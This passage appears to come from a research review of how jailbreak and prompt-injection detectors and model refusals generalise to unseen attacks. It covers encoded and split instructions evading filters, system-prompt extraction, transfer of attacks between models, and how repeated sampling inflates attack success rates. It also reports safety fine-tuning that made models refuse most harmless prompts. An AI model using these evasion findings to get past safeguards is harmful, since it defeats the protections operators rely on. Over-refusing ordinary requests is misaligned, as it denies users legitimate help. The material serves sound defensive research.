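Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising the style of the dataset they come from, without detecting whether they are harmful. Surface cues in benchmark requests can be used in the same way.

Based on the published counts, a classifier that identified every dataset perfectly, and otherwise used only the share of each that is malicious, would be right about 90% of the time on a random split. Its AUC would be about 0.97. Fomin's classifier did better than that, so it had learned more than how to tell the datasets apart. Its AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets also shows that much of what it learned carries over to new datasets.

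Datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the activations were first passed through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them as a much larger set of features, each meant to match a single concept.

The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails it was tested on when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Most of the non-Enron emails in the collection contain injected instructions, so without the Enron emails the classifier may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

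To find such shortcuts, Fomin measured how much the weight of each autoencoder feature changes when a dataset is removed:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A value near 1 means that the feature is about equally useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with values below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for each model, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. With other cut-offs, the number for Llama ranges from 7 to 28.

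The measure can't distinguish a quirk of a dataset from a real sign of an attack type found only in that dataset. Mosscap contributed the most shortcuts, but it is also the only source of password-extraction attacks, so some of its features may simply detect attempts to get a password.

Removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

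Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Training the classifier to be unable to tell datasets apart improved held-out performance by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Three ways of reweighting the training prompts lowered held-out performance by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes had no effect. Setting the shortcut features to zero in Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.

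Of the remedies Fomin tested, the most harmful was removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, which lowered performance by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, so removing it makes attacks harder to identify. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

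### Leaving out a whole type of attack

A new dataset may contain familiar attacks, so Fomin also tested unfamiliar ones by holding out every dataset in a category at once. Across all categories, the AUC fell by a further 2.8 points, much less than the 8.4 points lost by holding out single datasets.

Most of the extra loss was in plain harmful requests. The classifier caught 71.1% of the requests in AdvBench or HarmBench when the other was still in the training data, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks the corresponding figures were 70.8% and 69.8%, but some jailbreaks remained in the training data because several of the mixed datasets contain them. Indirect injection was a cleaner test. Accuracy there was already poor, at 62.3%, when only one of the three datasets was left out, and it barely changed, to 61.6%, when all three were.

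In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) controlled the training data more tightly by writing a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Akhi used it to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3, a small language model often used for classification. When Akhi split the prompts randomly into training and test sets, the classifier labeled every test prompt correctly. That test was very easy, since 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

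In the harder test, Akhi left three types of attack out of training: encoded instructions (obfuscation), instructions split into parts (payload splitting), and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

The classifier caught every attack of the types it was trained on, even though their wording and the documents around them were new. It caught about 45% of the attacks of types left out of its training. Within that group, it caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded prompts. About nine tenths of the attacks it missed were encoded prompts.

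New wording therefore did not lower this classifier's detection rate, but one new type of attack lowered it sharply. A split instruction still contains most of the words that give it away, while an encoded one may contain none that a small classifier can recognize. However, Akhi's prompts come from a limited set of templates, and the classifier caught only 22.2% of human-written injections from a public dataset, so new wording by new authors did make a difference.

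Akhi then added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data. Combined accuracy on the harmless prompts and the remaining encoded and split attacks rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding more data of the old types or using a larger version of DeBERTa had no consistent effect. Neves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while building GuardNet, whose early versions improved much more from extra datasets than from stronger regularisation or longer training.

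In a further test, Akhi encoded and split harmless instructions as well, using structures that were not in the training data. The results make the improvement look less impressive.

| Prompts with new structures | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks caught | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless encoded prompts allowed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split attacks caught | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless split prompts allowed | 76.7% | 35.3% |

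For encoded prompts, the average of the two rates fell from 57.7% to 52.7%; guessing would achieve 50%. The classifier had learned to block encoded text largely regardless of its content. An operator who expects no legitimate encoded prompts might be happy with that. But in a test with only malicious examples of the new type, the classifier would have appeared to generalise almost perfectly.

### When the left-out prompts are a different kind of thing

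The drop for protectai-v2 looks much more dramatic, from a perfect F1 score on private prompts to zero on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues call it a "complete failure to generalize to attacks published after its release".

But JailbreakBench also differs in kind from the private prompts, because its requests are plain. Fomin ran the same detector on several kinds of attack, which makes it possible to check whether their age or their kind matters. The detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench dates from 2023 and this version of the detector from 2024, so the age of the attacks can't explain the misses.

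In a second check, Biswas tested protectai-v2 with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. It missed only 14% of a public set of jailbreaks, but 65% to 69% of instructions hidden in documents. It can evidently detect many jailbreaks outside the private set.

So protectai-v2 probably detects signs of manipulation, which plain requests lack. LlamaGuard, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, showed the opposite pattern in Fomin's tests, catching 97.4% of the plain harmful requests but 28.9% of the jailbreaks. Either filter would seem to get much worse if a tester switched it from its own task to the other's.

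The F1 score of zero must come from a fixed threshold. Neves and colleagues say they report the best F1 score at any threshold, but that would be at least 0.667 on this balanced test, the score from flagging every prompt. The detector's AUC on JailbreakBench was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

The task changes in a similar way in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They trained low-compute classifiers on four sources of prompts and tested them on five others. Most of the classifiers rely on counts of words or short strings of characters. All of them had F1 scores below 0.43 on the held-out sources, although 97% of the test prompts were malicious and flagging every prompt would have scored about 0.98. The training sources are mainly collections of jailbreaks, while the held-out ones include AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and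 StrongREJECT, so classifiers that had learned what jailbreaks look like had to detect harmful requests without any disguise.

This is a weakness if the operator wants one filter for both jobs. But it is weak evidence about new jailbreaks, because most of the held-out prompts are not jailbreaks.

### Two defences that lost almost nothing

Two recent papers report that a defence worked about as well on unseen attacks as on familiar ones. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a mechanism that learns to strengthen or weaken some of a chat model's attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text. It doesn't change the model's weights or use a separate filter. They trained it on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They then tested it on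 those three types and six others.

Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 28.8% across five models and nine attack types. It fell to 3.4% with 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, and to about 1% with 60 of each. With the larger training set, the models refused about 99% of attacks, both for attack types in that set and for types left out of it. They still answered 96.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

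Five of the six unseen attacks, however, use the model's gradients to search for text, as GCG does, and one of them is a variant of GCG. Three were also weak, succeeding only about 20% of the time against the undefended models. With the smaller training set, hand-written jailbreaks got through most often on Llama-3.1, DeepSeek and OpenChat, even though the defence had trained on them.

The sixth attack, PAIR, is a better test. It uses a second language model to rewrite the request over several rounds, and it succeeded 51% of the time against the undefended models. The defence cut this to about 8% with the smaller training set and 2% with the larger one. This is good evidence that the defence transfers to a different search method, although PAIR's fluent prompts may resemble the hand-written jailbreaks in the training data.

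Those tests apparently used attack prompts prepared against the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues also let GCG and PAIR adapt to the defended models. They had trained the defence on only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, so both attacks were new to it. The average success rate fell from 41% without the defence to 15% with it. For PAIR against Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 28.5% to 21.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

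The other study concerns attacks that try to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chat model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks for patterns across a user's queries. They left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms.

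To produce queries, one family paraphrases, another optimises the text, a third trains an attacking agent and the fourth mutates existing prompts. The part of the system that makes the final decision uses only how similar the queries are to one another and how those similarities are connected, not their text. All four families tend to send many closely related queries, so a family whose wording is new to the detector can still produce similarity patterns like those in its training data.

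Relying on such a trait makes sense if attackers can't easily avoid it. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks succeed in a single turn and that repeated attempts need not resemble each other. Those cases would test how widely the detector works, but none of the four held-out families was chosen to represent them. A separate classifier screens individual queries, but the test on unseen families does not measure how well that classifier generalises.

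### How far the left-out attacks differ from the training data

The results vary less erratically once one looks at what the left-out attacks have in common with the training data.

| Study | Left out of training | In common with the training data | Caught when familiar | Caught when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues | One of four leakage attacks | Many similar queries | Not reported for this test | 99.98% |
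| Obidov and colleagues, larger training set | Six jailbreak methods | For five, a search like GCG's | 99% | 99% |
| Akhi | Split instructions | The aim and most of the words | 100%, other types | 88% |
| Fomin | Plain harmful requests | The aim of some jailbreaks | 71%, one similar dataset in training | 45% |
| Akhi | Encoded instructions | The aim, but few readable words | 100%, other types | 18% |

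The percentages come from different tasks, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. Detectors did well on left-out attacks that still contained the feature they had learned to rely on, and badly on attacks that lacked it.

An attack family's name is a poor guide to how new it is to a classifier. Fomin puts AdvBench and HarmBench in the same category, yet when each was held out separately, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which have little in common with requests for help with a crime. Two datasets under one label can differ more than two attack families do, so a result on "unseen families" should include some measure of how far they are from the training data. Akhi's small addition of training examples offers one practical measure. If a few dozen examples of a type change the result completely, the type was new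 to the classifier.

### From filters to the refusals of chat models

Developers put filters of this kind in front of chat models, so the results apply directly to a whole system. They apply less directly to a chat model's own refusals. Fomin's classifiers take a chat model's activations as input, but Fomin notes that their results show what the classifier detects, not whether the model would refuse.

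Filters and chat models differ most clearly on prompts that are hard to read. A filter that can't decode a prompt may pass it on to a chat model that can. If the chat model can't decode it either, its answer will probably be useless and the attack will fail. Akhi's 18% for encoded prompts therefore shows a risk of putting small filters in front of capable models, but it is little evidence of what those models would refuse.

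Using a larger model may not solve the problem of unfamiliar data. Fomin's held-out AUC was 0.910 with activations from Llama-3.3-70B, almost the same as with the 8-billion-parameter model. But both classifiers learned from the same 17 datasets, whereas a commercial chat model learns to refuse from far more varied material and also has broad knowledge of what is harmful.

The direct test is to leave attack types out of a chat model's own safety training. Mazeika and colleagues did this early on by training a model against GCG alone, which helped less against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR. As a baseline, Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned their five chat models in the ordinary way on the same three attack types. With 30 examples, the attack success rate averaged 3.9% over all nine types, which looks like excellent generalisation.

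Models that refuse almost everything will also refuse attack types left out of their training, and these models gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts. Four of the five also scored no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, sometimes did better. With 30 examples, Gemma-3-27B refused every harmful test prompt, including all six unseen types, and answered 96.2% of the harmless ones, though it refused 23.2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Vicuna-13B also refused every attack and answered 80.6% of the harmless prompts. When Obidov and colleagues gave Vicuna 120 examples instead of 30, it answered only 22.0% of the harmless prompts. Training on a few attack types can evidently make a model refuse other types, but in these small experiments it often made the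 model refuse harmless requests as well.

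## Whether the ranking of models survives a change of attacks

Someone choosing between two models doesn't need to know exactly how often each will fail. If every model's attack success rate is 30 percentage points higher on new attacks, the public rates badly understate the risk but still identify the safer model.

A ranking can also stay the same even when errors distort the rates. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, all the rates rise but the order doesn't change. Maple and colleagues warn that their unsafe-response rates are imprecise, but they grade each model by dividing its rate by that of a fixed reference model, which removes some of the shared error. They caution that the judge's errors may differ between models, and those errors would not cancel.

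### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tests. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

Suppose five models have attack success rates of 2%, 5%, 9%, 14% and 20% on public prompts, and 40%, 35%, 60%, 55% and 80% on new ones. From lowest rate to highest, their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the public prompts and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on the new ones. Every rate is at least 30 points higher on the new prompts, but the order barely changes. Four models move by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

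Something similar happened in image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks by repeating the original procedure with new images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

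A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%. The few changes in rank were mostly between models with similar scores. The top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their scores on the old images had differed by only 0.4 points.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop.

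But they made their new images as similar in kind to the old ones as they could. A new attack family changes the kind of prompt, and developers may have trained their models against some families and not others, so there is less reason to expect the ranking of models to hold.

### Young's guard models

Young published the accuracy of nine guard models on public and new prompts but did not compare the two rankings. The ranks below are calculated from those figures. The "harmful only" column uses estimates that exclude the harmless prompts. Excluding them does not change the order on the new prompts.

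| Guard model | Public rank, all prompts | Public rank, harmful only | New rank | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 34% |
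| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3% |

The rank correlation between public and new prompts is 0.10 for the published accuracies, so a model's rank on the public prompts seems to barely predict its rank on the new ones. The correlation is 0.57 for harmful prompts alone.

Most of the disagreement comes from two models. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best on the new prompts, but they block about a third of harmless ones. This lowers their accuracy on the public set but barely affects it on the new set, which has only ten harmless prompts. Without these two models, the correlation for the published accuracies would be 0.68.

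A good guard model catches harmful prompts without blocking harmless ones, so one simple score is the percentage of harmful prompts caught minus the percentage of harmless prompts blocked. By this score, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B comes first on the new prompts with 32 points and WildGuard second with 30. Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma-9B tie for third with 21, and the two models that block too much drop to 14. The three leaders on public prompts still lead, but by much less.

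Nine models are too few to tell whether the ranking holds when the attacks change. The approximate 95% interval is −0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.57 and −0.6 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.10. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because six of the nine models form three pairs, each from a single product line.

The ranking of the four guard models in Ming and colleagues' averages changed less. It was the same on new kinds of harm as on the public benchmarks, and on new disguises only the top two models swapped places.

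### A comparison with public leaderboards

The Failure-First project compared attack success rates from its own tests with published results for the same models. Only four of the models had JailbreakBench results, and the rank correlation for those four was −0.2. In a blog post, the project suggests that safety "is not one thing", because its tests include robot scenarios while the public benchmarks mostly use openly harmful text.

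That may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. Three models accounted for the largest discrepancies, and Failure-First traced two of them mainly to mismatched versions:

| Model | Failure-First | JailbreakBench | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 32% | Failure-First used a copy with its safety training removed |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 60% | Failure-First used a free hosted version that may have had extra filters |
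| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 16% | Different attacks, and only 35 results |

Failure-First also had 37 results for the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, none of which showed full compliance. Swapping in that one version would change the correlation from −0.2 to about −0.7. With only four models, even identical or exactly reversed rankings would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Failure-First advises against citing the correlation until it covers at least ten matched models.

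### Eighteen models with and without jailbreaks

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a larger table in *ForesightSafety Bench*. They tested 18 chat models on six categories of harm, first with direct requests and then with five jailbreak methods. The percentages imply about 300 direct requests and 1,500 attacked ones per model. They report that jailbreaks caused a "substantial reshuffling of safety rankings", and the rank correlation between direct and jailbreak results, calculated from their averages, is only 0.30. The table here shows seven of the 18 models.

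| Model | Direct requests | Rank | Under jailbreaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 1 (tied) | 0.07% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 1 (tied) | 4.33% | 9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33% | 4 (tied) | 11.07% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 12 (tied) | 0.27% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.33% | 16 | 1.73% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 17 | 33.07% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 18 | 45.33% | 18 |

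Some of this reshuffling is noise. Half of the 18 models gave two or fewer harmful answers to the direct requests, so chance largely decides their order. The same problem affects the study's science prompts, where most models' direct rates were between 23% and 27%.

But noise can't explain most of it. We can estimate the noise by splitting the six categories of harm into two groups of three and ranking the models separately on each. For direct requests, the two rankings correlate at 0.68. With this much noise, the direct and jailbreak rankings should still correlate at about 0.9 if both tests measured the same property. The actual correlation is 0.30, and the upper end of its 95% interval is only about 0.7.

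Under jailbreaks, the correlation between the two groups of harms is 0.97, so changing the harm while keeping the attacks the same hardly affected the ranking of models.

These results compare plain requests with attacked ones, so they don't show what happens when one set of attacks replaces another. They suggest that a ranking based on plain requests, such as those in AdvBench, poorly predicts how recent models rank under attack, though the success rates on plain requests did identify the two weakest models.

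### From one set of attacks to another

The best test would rank many models on known attacks, then rank them again on attacks that none of their developers had seen. No published table does exactly that, but some large studies come closer than Tong and colleagues do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran 37 attack methods against 20 models. They give average attack success rates in the text for six of them, and five of those also appear in Tong and colleagues' table:

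| Model | Tong and colleagues, five methods | Wang and colleagues, 37 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07% | 13.44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.53% | 33.34% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 3.93% | 54.13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.60% | 72.46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.07% | 37.60% |

The rates differ greatly, but four of the five models are in the same order in both studies. The exception is Qwen3-Max, and the two teams may have tested different releases of it. The rank correlation for all five models is 0.70, compared with about 0.2 between the direct rates and Wang and colleagues' averages. Five models are too few to prove anything, and some of the attack methods may be the same in both studies. Still, this is what one would expect if a model's resistance to one mixture of jailbreaks predicts its resistance to another better than its refusal of direct requests does.

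An average over many attacks can hide large differences between them. Wang and colleagues report that one multi-turn method had a success rate of 1.5% against Grok 4.1 Fast, while another had 90.5%. A benchmark that included only the first method would rank the model among the safest. The strongest methods also exceeded 90% against some advanced models. If an attack nearly always works on every model, the differences between models are too small to give a useful ranking.

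*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models against 19 attacks. Without added defences, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had overall attack success rates below 3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B exceeded 20%. The team released its full results, so other researchers could calculate how well the ranking under each attack predicts the ranking under the other 18.

There is also some evidence that differences between developers last. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares four model families and finds the same order in two successive generations, with Claude the most resistant and Pixtral the most vulnerable. This shows that the order held when the models changed, but not that it would hold if the attacks changed. The study also found that the prompt scenario explained more of the variation in results than the model did. That alone needn't change the ranking, because a prompt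 may be harder for every model. The ranking changes when a prompt is hard for one model and easy for another.

### Why attacks transfer between models

Rankings change when the attacks change because models have different weaknesses. If all models had the same weaknesses and differed only in how strong an attack had to be to succeed, any reasonable set of attacks would rank them the same way. Transfer studies measure how far models share weaknesses by testing whether attacks that work on one model also work on another.

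Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 attacks to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and sent the resulting prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model, and a judge scored each answer. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores, and counted the prompt as a success if the highest score was at least 0.5 out of 1.

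For each pair of models, they used the AUC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts, by checking whether both place the same prompts close together.

An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Transfer between very similar models was never weak, but between dissimilar models it varied from weak to strong. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similarity also seems to cause transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, the two became more similar and attacks transferred better between them.

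A test on one model is therefore most informative about closely related models. But a high AUC means only that the same prompts tend to work on both models. 5% of the prompts could still work on one model and 60% on the other, so transfer doesn't directly show which model is safer.

Transfer could also bias a ranking. If testers develop their attacks on one model, similar models may look weaker than they would under attacks developed on a different model. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate attack prompts for all 49 models, which may have put other Llama models at a disadvantage.

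Even models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 small models built from 25 sets of pretraining data. They pretrained three models on each set, then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each version failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

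Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same pattern of weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The same attack template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

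Rankings can change even when the attacks stay fixed. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of datasets by how often the models trained on them failed to refuse. Using one model per dataset reversed the order given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. A developer who compares two training methods using one model of each could easily pick the worse method.

The largest of these models has only 1 billion parameters, and the differences between datasets were small (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Commercial models often differ by far more than that under attack, so their ranking should be less sensitive to chance variation between training runs.

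## How attempts, attack variants and judges change the rate

Tong and colleagues reported an attack success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 that was less than a seventh of the rate Wang and colleagues reported, probably in large part because the two teams used different attacks. A rate also depends on how many attempts the tester makes at each goal, which version of an attack the tester reports, and what the judge counts as harmful. Changing any of these can move the rate for the same model by tens of percentage points, and so create or hide a gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

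### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates patients' chances in general. In their view, two rates can support a claim about which model is safer if the probabilities behind them are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition.

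To define the probability that an attack succeeds, a tester has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and what the attacker can do. The judge only approximates the definition of a harmful answer, and the benchmark prompts only approximate the range of goals. If either approximation is poor, a larger sample won't correct the resulting error, and a confidence interval won't reflect it.

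Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 "harmful" prompts in an earlier study represent harmful requests poorly. A high attack success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety. The models in that study answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts with no attack. Some of the prompts are innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

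### Repeated attempts

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and the other, GCG, 31%. For the first attack, the researchers sampled eight answers under each of 49 model settings and counted a goal as a success if the best of the 392 answers was harmful. For GCG, they sampled one answer per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates estimate different things and can't show which attack is better.

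They then reran the first attack's settings on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others worked less often.

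The invented figures below show why that matters. In each row, the average success rate for a single attempt over 100 prompts is 20%.

| How often the prompts succeed | One attempt | At least one success in 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 always, 80 never | 20% | 20% |
| 20 succeed 80% of the time, 80 succeed 5% of the time | 20% | 94% |
| All succeed 20% of the time | 20% | Almost 100% |

The number of attempts also changes the size of the gap between public and new prompts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on every public prompt and 5% of the time on every new one. With one attempt per prompt, the gap is 4 points. With 50 attempts, at least one succeeds on 39% of public prompts and 92% of new ones, a gap of 53 points. With 392 attempts, the gap falls to 2 points. Even a study that treats both sets of prompts alike can therefore find a small or large gap in the same model, depending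 on the number of attempts.

Simply repeating a prompt can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little, but a new attack that needs many attempts should at least succeed more often than plain repetition.

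The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone running an open-weight model at home can try thousands of times, while someone using a commercial service may lose their account after a few tries.

### Variants of one attack

Most attacks have settings, such as a choice of template or the number of rounds of rewriting, and papers often headline the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside it. The variant sensitivity measure is

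VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many variants succeeds. Union coverage is the share of goals for which at least one variant succeeds.

Suppose a tester tries three variants on ten goals. Variant A succeeds on goals 1 to 5, B on goals 4 to 6, and C only on goal 7. Their success rates are 50%, 30% and 10%, with a mean of 30%, so the variant sensitivity is (50 − 30)/50 = 0.4. Together they succeed on seven goals, so union coverage is 70%. The headline rate of 50% is therefore higher than the average variant's rate but lower than an attacker could reach by using all three.

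Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found large differences of this kind on 100 HarmBench requests. They ran PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, with three templates and up to three rounds. Against Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations succeeded 69% of the time and the average was 39.7%, for a variant sensitivity of 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 variants of an encoding attack succeeded only 17% of the time, but at least one variant succeeded on 43% of the requests.

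Both measures depend on which variants the tester includes. Against Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 encoding variants never succeeded. Leaving out those 15 would lower variant sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.66, even though the attack would be the same.

Another problem with union coverage is that every extra variant is also an extra attempt. With one round of rewriting, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests, and together they covered 48%. If each template's successes had fallen on requests at random, the expected coverage would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that different templates work on different requests, but running one template three times might have covered about as many. They ran each combination only once per request, so they can't tell whether the added coverage came from using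 different templates or from making more attempts.

Choosing the best variant can also bias a comparison between known and new attacks. If a tester tuned the known attacks, as MLCommons did, but ran the new ones untuned, the measured gap in success rates would be too small.

### Reruns of published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* tested whether published rates hold when someone else runs the attack. It used language-model agents to rebuild 30 attacks from their papers and, for 22 of them, the original code. It then ran each attack with the original paper's prompts and target model, and with the same judge where feasible. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports that the new rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Differences for individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

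The procedure favoured the attacks slightly, because an attack got an extra round of repair if its rate was more than 10 points below the published rate, but not if it was too high. Without those repairs, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates, which is still close. Details of the code affected the rate more. The agents rebuilt five attacks both from the paper alone and with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers.

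Published rates are often repeatable under the original conditions, but those conditions differ from paper to paper. The *Jailbreak Foundry* slides cite one attack with a rate of 82.2% on AdvBench against GPT-4 and another with 88.0% on JailbreakBench against GPT-4o, but we can't tell from these rates which attack is stronger because the benchmarks and target models differ.

The project also ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same AdvBench prompts and judge. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, averages hid large differences between attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The average for GPT-OSS-120B was only 9%, and half of the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

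Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the target's replies had the highest average success rate, at 60.3%. But against GPT-5.1 they averaged 26.8%, while attacks that draw many candidates and keep the best averaged 50.9%. Even so, Nasr and colleagues found that defences which score well on fixed lists tend to do far worse against adaptive attackers.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested whether attack successes repeat. They ran four attacks on five open-weight models, with a guard model as the judge. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count as successful. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks didn't change.

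The inconsistency came from the judge. When the judge's temperature was zero, ten verdicts gave the same result as one. For one multi-turn attack, the success rate based on ten verdicts was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at temperature 1.

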